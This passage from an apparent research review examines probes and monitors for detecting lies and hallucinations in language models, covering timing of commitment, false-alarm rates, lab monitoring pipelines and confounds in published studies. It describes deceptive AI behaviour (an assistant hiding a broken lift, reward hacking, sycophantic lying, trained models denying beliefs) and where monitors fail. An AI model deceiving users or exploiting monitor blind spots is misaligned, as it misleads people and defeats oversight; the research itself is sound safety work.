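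The length of the stretch could also help the detector directly. An honest run's decisive step is its admission of the problem, while a deceptive run's may be the creation of a false file partway through the task. If one of these usually comes earlier, the detector is comparing averages over different numbers of steps, and an average over three steps may differ from one over fifteen regardless of the agent's intent. Using the same number of steps from the start of every run avoids this problem. The AUROC of 0.800 after ten steps therefore suggests that length isn't the whole explanation.

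Task type is another possible confound. Two of the five types involved several stages and produced longer runs. The training penalises the detector for relying on differences between task types within the honest group or within the deceptive group. But if one type led mostly to lies and another mostly to honest reports, recognising the task would still help the detector. The chance-level result at the first step is some evidence against this, because the prompt has already described the task by then. After ten steps, however, the mix of tasks has changed because many of the shorter runs have ended.

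To exclude both confounds, researchers would need to calculate the AUROC within each task type, among runs of similar length. They should also compare the detector with a baseline that uses only the task type and the number of steps.

Even then, a rising AUROC would not show that the agent decided around step ten. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each prompt always leads to the same outcome if the tools respond identically, apart from rounding effects. The honest and deceptive runs therefore come from different tasks, and a detector may pick up properties of the task that make a lie likely. The rise shows when these detectors could detect the outcome, but one trained specifically on the first step might find more signal there. Steering changed some of the outcomes, which is better evidence that the detected states matter, but the researchers caution that their labels describe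 behaviour, not intent.

### A secret choice that nobody made

Predicting a lie early does not show that the model had secretly planned it. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, a model told to choose an option in secret has made no choice that a later answer could reveal, because every run is in the same state until the model answers.

After the instruction to choose an option, his software inserted five further questions with scripted answers. It could stop at any of six points to ask which option the model had chosen. In an illustration of the apparent drift, the model answers 3 at first, then 7, 1 and 8. The model could even deduce an answer of 8 at the end, since the scripted answers had ruled out every other option by then.

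The drift almost disappeared when the prompt named a secret option, and the models assigned that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. When Shkolnikov asked for the value listed under the option instead of its number, the models gave the right value in all 160 cases, so they could evidently retain a secret once they had one.

In a third version, he let the model name an option at random and kept that answer in the conversation. The model's later preference matched it in about 99% of cases. When asked why it had chosen that option, the model gave reasons for whichever one it had named, so a model can tell a consistent story about an earlier choice that was made at random.

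This matters when researchers ask a model about its motives. Suppose the hotel assistant tells a guest the lift works and later says it meant to hide the fault from the start. The model generates this confession from a conversation that already contains the lie, so the confession might be correct, but it is not evidence that a plan existed before the lie.

The experiment does not rule out hidden intentions in general. A prompt can make one answer far more likely than the others before the model writes anything, and a model can record a plan in its reasoning. When researchers use sampling, an agent's earlier actions differ from run to run, so its hidden states can differ too. To support a claim of prior intent, researchers would have to find a difference in hidden states before the lie, show that it predicts which runs will lie, and show that changing it changes the outcome.

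A probe at the end of the prompt can't distinguish lies from honest answers among runs that share a prompt, because those runs also share the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The probe gives them all the same score, so its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. Its AUROC across different prompts can be much higher. Suppose half of the prompts lead to a lie in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%, and the probe gives one score to every prompt in the first group and a lower score to every prompt in the second. If we pick a random lie and a random honest answer, the lie has the higher score 81% of the time and the scores tie 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though every prompt could lead to either outcome.

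### How many alarms would be right?

Test sets often contain equal numbers of lies and honest replies, but a monitor in use would mostly check honest ones. Suppose the hotel assistant lies in 1% of its replies, and a monitor catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest replies. Among 10,000 replies, the monitor catches 80 of the 100 lies but also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest replies. Only 80 of the 575 flagged replies, or 14%, are lies.

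In general, if a share *p* of replies are lies, and the monitor flags a share *d* of the lies and *f* of the honest replies, the share of alarms that are right is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

| Replies that are lies | Lies caught | Honest replies flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 50% |
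| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |

When the same monitor flags an answer as a lie, it is right 94% of the time on a balanced test set and 14% of the time in the hotel. For half of its flags in the hotel to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% without it missing more lies.

An AUROC does not directly give any of these rates. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 means catching about 57% of lies at a 5% false-alarm rate. If 1% of replies were lies, only about 10% of the alarms would flag actual lies. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a monitor's designers need to measure its detection rate at the false-alarm rate they can accept.

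Early detection makes false alarms more likely, because the monitor does not know when a signal will appear and has to keep checking. Suppose it checks every token of a 200-token reply and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest reply is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Keeping that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per token, or one in 3,900. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the checks are not independent. If 200 checks behaved like 20 independent ones, the chance of a false alarm would be about 18%. The designers could measure this chance directly by running the monitor on complete honest replies of realistic length.

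Raising the threshold or requiring several high scores in a row could reduce false alarms, but would also delay some alarms and let some lies go undetected. In the hotel reply, the probe's forecast reaches 80% at token 9 but doesn't reach 95% until token 29, so raising the threshold from 80% to 95% would cut the warning before "working" from 24 tokens to 4.

### What laboratories say about such monitors

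One way to handle false alarms is to check alarms again. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that does this for the company's internal use of its models. Probes on hidden states form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and a human response. The system looks for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour in general, not only lies.

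Suppose that, in the hotel example, a reviewer checks the 575 alarms as a second layer and confirms 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 64 lies and about 25 honest replies, so 72% of the remaining alarms are correct. However, the system now misses 36 of the 100 lies instead of 20. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. If both tend to flag the same honest replies, more false alarms will remain.

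A monitor that works in real time does not necessarily detect a lie before the answer begins. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats on the measure of success instead of doing the task properly, and which can involve deception. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has built probes to detect the signal as it occurs, but the signal may not appear before the cheating starts.

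In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read hidden states, because models are becoming better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable of this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of a model's thinking appears in its text, a monitor that reads only the text will miss more.

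Anthropic has developed a method that translates hidden states into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A lie detector also has to find beliefs that the model does not state. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a faithful description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

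## Do honest mistakes become settled in the same way as lies?

Suppose the hotel assistant is about to write "The lift is working" when the lift is broken, and an alarm goes off. If the context says nothing about the lift, the alarm may have detected that the model lacks the information. If the context includes the maintenance notice, the alarm may have detected a conflict between the notice and the answer. The decoder may also pick "working" by chance even though the model favours "broken", in which case there is no settled falsehood to detect until the word is picked. These differences matter because an alarm that responds only to missing information would miss a lie.

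### What hallucination detectors respond to

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates honest mistakes that rely on an association with the subject of the sentence from those that don't. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the mistake as relying on an association. "Chicago" would be an example, since Obama lived there, while a random city given for an unknown person would be a mistake of the other kind.

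The table shows how well four detectors separated each kind of mistake from correct answers in Llama-3-8B.

| Detector | AUROC, mistakes with little link to the subject | AUROC, mistakes from a strong association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

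Page views identified the first kind of mistake almost as well as the probes did, so a hallucination detector may be responding in large part to how obscure the subject is. The detectors were weak or useless on the second kind, which resembles correct answers internally. Some of that resemblance results from the sorting rule, but changing hidden states that weren't used in the sorting gave the same result. The study did not test lies. Like the second kind of mistake, however, a lie about a well-known subject would draw on what the model has learned, so a detector of ignorance would probably miss it.

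A model's ignorance can even make its answer honest. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) puts the same reply, "I do not know the answer", after 60 questions that a 70-billion-parameter model can answer and 60 that nobody can. The reply is a lie in the first case and honest in the second. Because the wording is identical, it cannot explain a direction that separates the two sets of hidden states.

Researchers have confused lies with mistakes since the early probing work. Probes often judged facts more accurately than the models' own answers did, so some researchers described the models as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that description on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common on only one of three datasets, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. Most disagreements arose because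 the probe or the model was unsure.

### One prompt, two outcomes

Running one prompt many times is the cleanest way to find out when a mistake becomes settled. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) generated 20 completions for each of 61 prompts with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 of the prompts, which he called split, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated.

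In the prompt-by-prompt counts, 12 of the 14 prompts with a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", were split, although the paper's summary gives 13. Only 8 of the 22 prompts about invented things, such as the "Edict of Valstrom", were split, and 11 never led to a correct completion. Some honest mistakes are therefore almost settled by the prompt, as many instructed lies are, while others are still open when generation begins.

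To locate the split, Akarlar compared the model's next-token probabilities in correct and hallucinated runs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)),

where *p*(*v*) is the average probability of token *v* in hallucinated runs, *q*(*v*) is the average in correct runs, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the two averages are the same, *D* is 0. Before the first generated token it has to be 0, since the runs share a prompt. After one token, *D* ranged from 0.12 to 19.25, and it had passed 0.5 in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed.

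Akarlar concludes that the model commits at the first token, based partly on further experiments that swapped hidden states between runs. This is plainly right for some prompts, such as "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". The model continued with "Naypyidaw" or "Yangon", so the first token was already part of the answer and the lead was zero.

For longer completions, the divergence is weaker evidence that the outcome is settled. Once two runs contain different words, their next-token probabilities differ, whether or not either run is heading for a falsehood. Two groups of correct runs would diverge too, and comparing them would show how much of the jump is related to truth. To establish that the outcome is settled after one token, a researcher would have to resample from that point and find that nearly all continuations end the same way. The labels are also rough because software assigned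 them by searching for expected words.

A prompt can still be riskier than another before generation starts. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) defines this risk as the total probability of all wrong answers:

*risk*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *x*) · wrong(*a*),

where *x* is the prompt, *a* is a possible answer, and wrong(*a*) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The Myanmar prompt gave a hallucinated answer 17 times out of 20, so its estimated risk is 85%. No detector that reads only the prompt can say which three runs will be correct.

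Akarlar trained a probe on the end of the prompt to predict each prompt's rate of hallucination. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual rates, but the probe had mostly learned to recognise the kind of prompt. Within each kind, the correlation was −0.05 for invented things and −0.20 for false premises, neither distinguishable from zero, and 0.45 for factual prompts, of which there were only 14.

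### When the right answer was available

The split prompts show that a model can make a mistake even when it could have given the right answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They asked models from the Qwen and Llama families 3,000 short trivia questions, generated the answers with greedy decoding, and looked at the token where each answer begins. In models trained to follow instructions, this is the first token of the reply.

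A correct answer can begin in several ways, so the researchers added up the probabilities of every first token that fits an accepted wording. In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and all the accepted first tokens together had about half of the probability. But "Mos", the start of "Moscow", had 0.312, more than any single accepted token, so the reply began with "Mos".

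Yeom and colleagues count the right answer as available if its first tokens have a total probability of at least 0.2. They call a wrong reply a commitment failure if the right answer was available. The table gives results for some of the nine instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Wrong replies | Commitment failures | Those that also began with a wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
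| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

Both percentages are shares of all wrong replies. The first is hard to interpret as a measure of what models know, because in about 80% of commitment failures the reply starts with an accepted token and then goes wrong. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the full probability of "Adam" is counted towards Adam Smith, even if "Adam Smith" was never the model's most likely answer. Some of these replies may also be correct but worded in a way that the list of accepted answers doesn't include.

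The last column is better evidence because it counts only mistakes where the model gave the right beginnings substantial probability but started with something else. On this stricter count, 3% to 10% of mistakes were failures to choose an available answer. Even this can overcount, because "C" and "Saint" begin many other names.

The share of such mistakes rises with model size, but larger models did not always make more of them. Between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the number of strict cases fell from 178 to 170, while other mistakes became much rarer.

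Yeom and colleagues also asked what distinguishes a strict failure from a correct reply. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable accepted token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in correct replies with at least 0.2 on the right answer. Some gap was inevitable, because in a failure some wrong token is at least as probable as every accepted one, so no accepted token can have a probability above 0.5.

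The effect of instruction tuning is more informative. In strict failures, the probability of the winning wrong token rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models. In the corresponding base models, which lack this training, it stayed at about 0.3. Large tuned models also rarely split the right answer's probability between wordings. They concentrated it on one beginning but gave a wrong beginning a higher probability. However, base models often open with filler words, so their first token may not be part of an answer.

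When Qwen3.5-9B had to answer in a full sentence, the total for accepted first tokens was near zero until the answer began. The model may still have had a preference earlier, because a sentence that starts "The cathedral is called" has no place for "Saint" until after "called". Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their arithmetic tasks by scoring complete final lines.

### Before the first word of the answer

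A mistake can depend on which token the decoder picks, which limits how well mistakes can be detected before the answer begins. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) measured how close probes come to that limit on 500 trivia questions. It compared probes that read hidden states before the first answer token with output confidence, a length-adjusted product of the finished answer's token probabilities.

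| Model | AUROC of the probe before the answer | AUROC of output confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.658 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probe in every model. Letting the probe read up to four tokens into the answer, and using its best result, put it ahead only in the two smallest models. Roy and colleagues see timing as the probe's advantage, since confidence in a whole answer can't be calculated until the model has written it. But the probability of the first token is available as early as the probe's result, so a fair test of early warning would compare those two.

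They also report that the signal is strongest before the answer in larger models. The drop over the next four tokens was statistically significant in two of the seven models, and in only one after correcting for multiple tests. Steering with the directions their probes found did not correct any answers.

Yeom and colleagues found a wider range on multiple-choice questions. Before the first token, probes had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.87 in instruction-tuned models and 0.50 to 0.63 in base Llama models. *HALP* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, and reports AUROCs of about 0.93 for three of them, using hidden states from three quarters of the way up the layers.

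Differences in question difficulty could explain much of this variation. A probe that detects hard questions does well on a test set that mixes easy and hard ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates this effect by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they could still help separate two attempts at the same question. The attempts already contained different text by then, so their hidden states could differ.

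### Standing by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined a different signal, which appears once the model has answered. The design comes from experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then decides whether to wait for its reward. The model answers a question and, in a separate step, rates its confidence. Later it sees its answer again and chooses whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Commitment here means this later choice to stand by an answer, not the initial choice of that answer.

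Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B, using 2,000 factual multiple-choice questions. The table gives the highest AUROC across layers.

| Position of the probe | Will the model stand by its answer? | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The model had not yet been told that it could withdraw its answer. The two probes also used almost perpendicular directions, so the signal for standing by an answer was not just a stronger version of the signal for correctness.

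Reported confidence followed the same pattern. Across eight models, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than for predicting whether the answer was correct. For confidence calculated from token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. The 0.16 gap could appear even if reported confidence measures only correctness, because a model that withdraws whenever its confidence is low will make confidence look like a good predictor of withdrawal. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of reported confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

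A strong signal after an answer may therefore mean that the model will defend the answer, and a mistake can produce such a signal as easily as a correct answer. The same seems to hold for lies. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asked models to report both belief in and commitment to their answers. In tests that never requested a falsehood, two model families reported belief that was 0.22 to 0.49 lower for deceptive answers than for others, while commitment was only 0.02 to 0.18 lower. If these self-reports are accurate, the gap between belief and commitment distinguishes a lie from an honest mistake, since a model that is honestly mistaken should report high levels of both.

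### Trained to lie and trained to be wrong

Isolating the conflict between a lie and what a model has learned requires honest mistakes that use the same words as the lie. *Rift* creates them by training two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The first learns to answer questions correctly, except when the word "TRIGGER" precedes the question. The second learns only the wrong answers. This gives three conditions: correct answers from the first model without the trigger, lies from the first model with it, and honest mistakes from the second model.

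The paper measures how many independent directions the hidden states occupy. It stacks the hidden states of all tokens in a layer into a matrix and calculates the matrix's singular values, which give the strength of each direction. The residual rank is the share that lies outside the eight strongest:

*RR* = 1 − (*σ*₁ + … + *σ*₈) / (sum of all *σ*ᵢ).

| Condition | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
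| Honest answer | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Lie after the trigger | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Model trained to be wrong | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The last two rows have the same wrong answers, but the residual rank is more than twice as high for the lies. The paper attributes the difference to a conflict between the lie and the fact.

The trigger itself is a simpler explanation. Only prompts in the lying condition contain it, and extra tokens tend to raise the residual rank. If all directions were equally strong, a prompt of 10 tokens would have a residual rank of 1 − 8/10, or 0.20, and one of 12 tokens would have 1 − 8/12, or 0.33. The two conditions without the trigger have almost identical values, as we would expect if the trigger caused the difference. A better control would be to train the second model with a trigger too, or to give the first model another trigger that leaves its answers correct.

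It is also uncertain whether GPT-2 lies in either version. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can easily hard-code a model to output falsehoods that have little to do with its beliefs. The first model may simply have learned a different response to each of two kinds of prompt. The second may still retain facts from its original training, which would make it a poor example of ignorance. GPT-2 small also has few facts for a falsehood to conflict with, since it answered only 13% of Roy and colleagues' trivia questions correctly.

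*Rift* also compares lies with real mistakes in larger models instructed to play a role in a story where the fact is different. In Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, the average residual rank was 0.117 for honest answers, 0.198 for hallucinations and 0.300 for lies, and every hallucination scored below every lie. In Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding averages were 0.198, 0.227 and 0.279. Hallucinations also scored above honest answers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the measure partly reflects uncertainty there.

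The role-play prompts were longer than the plain questions. On the smallest Qwen model, the researcher padded the honest prompts to the same length, and all 20 lies still scored higher than the matching honest answers. But the padding was a repeated word, "Note:", which adds fewer new directions than a varied instruction of the same length, and the check did not include hallucinations. The results are consistent with a signal of conflict in larger models but do not establish one. Because the measure pools a whole sequence of tokens, it also cannot show when a lie or a mistake became settled.

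### Wrong words and late layers

Models that describe images offer another comparison, since anyone can check whether an object they mention is in the picture. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, used the logit lens to follow such words through the layers of three models. For each word, they took the 40 tokens that the top layer ranked highest and added up the probability that each lower layer ℓ gave to those tokens:

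*M*(ℓ) = Σ *p*(*w* | ℓ), summed over the 40 tokens *w*.

A high value of *M* means that the layer already favours roughly the same words as the top layer. *M* was higher for objects that were in the picture than for hallucinated objects, mainly between layers 20 and 30. This suggests that true words settled at earlier layers on average, though *M* tracks the group of 40 candidates and not the chosen word alone.

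Uncertainty may explain the gap. A model that gives "dog" and "cat" similar probabilities could settle late even if both are in the picture. Fazli and colleagues also note that hallucinations often come later in long descriptions, so word position may explain some of the gap. Comparing true and false words at similar positions, with similar final probabilities, would separate these explanations.

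*Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025) describes a case in which the correct word, "brick", ranks first in intermediate layers, but the hallucinated word, "red", overtakes it near the top. "Red" never ranks first in the output of any single attention or feed-forward part, but it gains a little in layer after layer. A hallucination may be detectable before the wrong word moves ahead. *TruthLens* (2026) finds that hidden states for real and hallucinated objects become easier to separate mainly between 30% and 70% of the way through the layers, though the model's own word scores show little of this difference.

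*Can LLMs Lie?* located the important steps for instructed lies in the lower and middle layers, before the answer began. That looks earlier than the point at which "red" overtook "brick", but the prompt had asked for the lie, and the methods and models were different. *Rift* counted how many different tokens ranked first across the upper layers of GPT-2 small, and found more for lies than for honest answers or trained-in errors. The trigger could again explain the difference, and the lens works poorly on this model. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a monitor that flags words that settle late will catch some lies and some honest mistakes but won't distinguish between them.

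## Does a readable signal show that a decision has been made?

A probe can predict the outcome at token *t* before the model has decided, although studies that date a commitment with a probe often infer that the model had decided by then. In the hotel reply, the probe gives an 80% probability of a false answer at token 9, but the model would still admit the fault if it had to answer at that point.

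The probe could make that forecast even if the model has not decided to lie. It may be detecting the word the model is about to write, or the part of the prompt that stresses bookings. It may have learned that the model lies more often when asked about lifts than about breakfast, or that lies tend to be longer than honest replies. The prompt may also make a lie likely in every run, including those where the model ends up answering honestly.

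### The word about to appear

Han and colleagues designed emission-controlled probing to test for the first of these. Their main task is a set of artificial logic puzzles, each with several candidate answers. Every candidate appears once in the description and in the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. The model reasons in writing, naming various candidates, and finishes with an answer line.

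A probe for the final answer was accurate on Qwen3.5-4B only just before the model wrote that answer. Sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, accuracy was 18%, no better than guessing. It rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell to 39% two tokens after.

To separate the next word from the decision, the researchers looked for places where the two differ. They took the token just before the reasoning first names a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. On the same hidden states they trained two probes of the same design, one to identify the candidate about to appear and one to identify the final answer. With *K* candidates, guessing gets the final answer right 1/*K* of the time. The chance level for the next candidate is 1/(*K* − 1), because it is never the right answer. The emission gap compares the two probes after subtracting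 chance:

gap = (accuracy for next candidate − chance) − (accuracy for final answer − chance).

| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, artificial puzzles | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, artificial puzzles | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, public logic puzzles | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

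The last row is weaker evidence because it includes places where the right answer had already appeared in the reasoning. All three rows cover only traces that ended with the right answer.

To test whether the probe was too weak to find the final answer, Han and colleagues added a faint copy of the right candidate's representation to Qwen's hidden states and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 0.317 with the copy at a tenth of full strength and 0.249 at about a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 without the copy. Any natural signal of this kind must therefore have been very faint, though the model could still have stored the answer in another form.

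### When the final answer wins

The same paper contains a counterexample. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions with its thinking mode on. They used attention probes, which read all the text so far, to predict the next option letter to appear and the model's final answer. They tested the probes throughout the reasoning, wherever those two letters differed. At layer 22, the next-letter probe beat its baseline by 0.230 and the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 0.628.

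The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.402 even before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, so the signal was not a copy of recent text. The probe also tracked the model's own answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, it identified the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct letter 12% of the time.

Nobody knows why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by crossing two models with two tasks, but the next-candidate probes did not train reliably on the artificial puzzles. The labels may explain some of the difference in size, because the next letter keeps changing during a trace and is therefore harder to predict than the final answer, which stays the same.

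Even the strong result doesn't show when a decision was made. The question itself may favour the same option in every run, and a model can later output a choice that none of its earlier states contained, as in Shkolnikov's guessing game.

### The same test for lies

Nobody seems to have run this test on lies, and copying it directly would not work. Suppose the hotel assistant reasons before it replies, and the reasoning mentions both "working" and "broken". With only two candidates, if the next word differs from the final answer, the final answer must be the other word. A probe that detects only the next word could therefore predict every lie by reversing its output, and the chance level, 1/(*K* − 1), is 100%.

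Researchers would need all four combinations of next word and outcome:

| Next word | The reply will be a lie | The reply will be honest |
|---|---|---|
| "broken" | Guests won't book if they hear it is … | The notice is clear that the lift is … |
| "working" | It would be easier to write that it is … | A guest with luggage may assume it is … |

They would then compare lies with honest replies within each row. If the probe separates the two before "broken" and also before "working", the next word cannot explain the separation. If it separates them only when the rows are pooled, it has probably learned to detect the next word. The phrases in the table also differ in tone, so the probe should be required to beat a classifier that reads the same text.

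### A probe for the prompt

Jayabahu tested probes that, like Apollo's, were trained on instruction pairs. The probes separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one even on inserted replies that stated no value and so could not be lies. They did not consistently rank lies above honest answers when tested on the models' own answers in his game.

Compliance with instructions can also be mistaken for honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests probes on cases where truth conflicts with other properties that usually accompany it. One lie probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.000 when truth conflicted with how likely an answer was, but 0.105 when it conflicted with following the instruction. A score so far below chance suggests that the probe was responding largely to compliance.

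The choice of prompt can determine a study's conclusion. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal signal that it is being tested. One published study had found that this signal grows with model size, and another that it shrinks. Noël reproduced both results with one experimental design by changing only the prompt that announces the test. The problem could be fixed by adding more prompts, but not by adding more test questions. The point at which a model appears to commit to a falsehood could also depend on the prompt if it is measured with only one.

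### Topic and length

Models can sometimes tell from the question alone which replies are lies. The research group EleutherAI assembled 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B gives the same reply, that it doesn't know the answer. In half, the reply was a lie because the model had answered the question correctly five times out of five, while in the other half it had failed every time. Three other models separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, even though the replies were identical.

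The judges apparently used their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. Qwen 3.5 9B's ability to answer the question predicted Gemma's lies with an AUROC of about 0.82. A probe on Gemma's hidden states would have to exceed that figure before we could conclude that it detects more than the difficulty of the question.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison. It trains a simple classifier on features of the prompt, such as the year it mentions, its subject, its length and its keywords, and counts only the accuracy a probe adds beyond that baseline. The paper also includes obscure questions about events before the end of the model's training data. Without them, nearly every question the model got wrong would be about events after that point, and a probe for correctness could score well just by detecting recent dates.

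Response length is another simple clue. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do, because wrong answers tend to be longer. A probe at token 20 cannot measure the length of an unfinished reply, but it may detect a wordy style. Short replies also drop out of the sample at later tokens, as short runs did in the agent tests.

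Researchers can remove this clue by matching. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), test prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for everyday prompts. The researchers sorted the test prompts into 30 length bands and matched each band with the same number of everyday prompts. A study of lies could match replies by length in the same way, and also by token position.

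### Probes that do not transfer

A probe that detects a general decision to lie should work on kinds of lie it was not trained on. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But the probes did only slightly better than chance on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

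In sycophantic lying, a user claims expertise and states an answer, and the model abandons its own answer to agree. The researchers paired each such case with one in which the model kept its answer. Both cases in a pair had the same user biography and question, so neither detail could help the probe tell the cases apart. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then breaks the user's expectation, so Ying and colleagues label it as the lie.

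A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions form a spectrum, from general ones to ones that work in a single domain, and that a probe trained on one domain may miss a general direction that exists. They also compared probe directions using

similarity(*A*, *B*) = *w*_A · Σ*w*_B / √((*w*_A · Σ*w*_A)(*w*_B · Σ*w*_B)),

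where *w*_A and *w*_B are the two probes' weights and Σ describes how the test data's hidden states vary together. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary angle between directions. The fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely follow those of a probe made for that data will naturally do well on it.

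Joint training can succeed even if the model has no single variable for lying. The joint probe cannot be reading falsity alone, since it has to score true statements as lies in the expectation-inverted data. It may be adding up several narrower signals, which Ying and colleagues suggest as a reason why steering along the general direction failed to make a smaller Llama more truthful. In a study of timing, a rise in the joint score could therefore come from any of these signals. For instance, a change in apparent agreement with the user could be mistaken for a change in the model's decision about whether to lie.

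Training on many domains also covers only the kinds of lie that researchers thought to include. After entering a lie-detection competition in July 2026, EleutherAI tested five fixed linear probes on 28 collections of deceptive and honest replies. Every probe did very well on some collections but ranked lies significantly below honest replies on at least one other.

### From prompted lies to trained lies

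The lies that matter most for safety may come from a model's training rather than from an instruction in the prompt. Cooney and Africa therefore compared lies induced by a prompt with lies from 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some behaviour. One kind, for example, assumes that the user is a woman and denies making that assumption when asked. The researchers kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief it denied.

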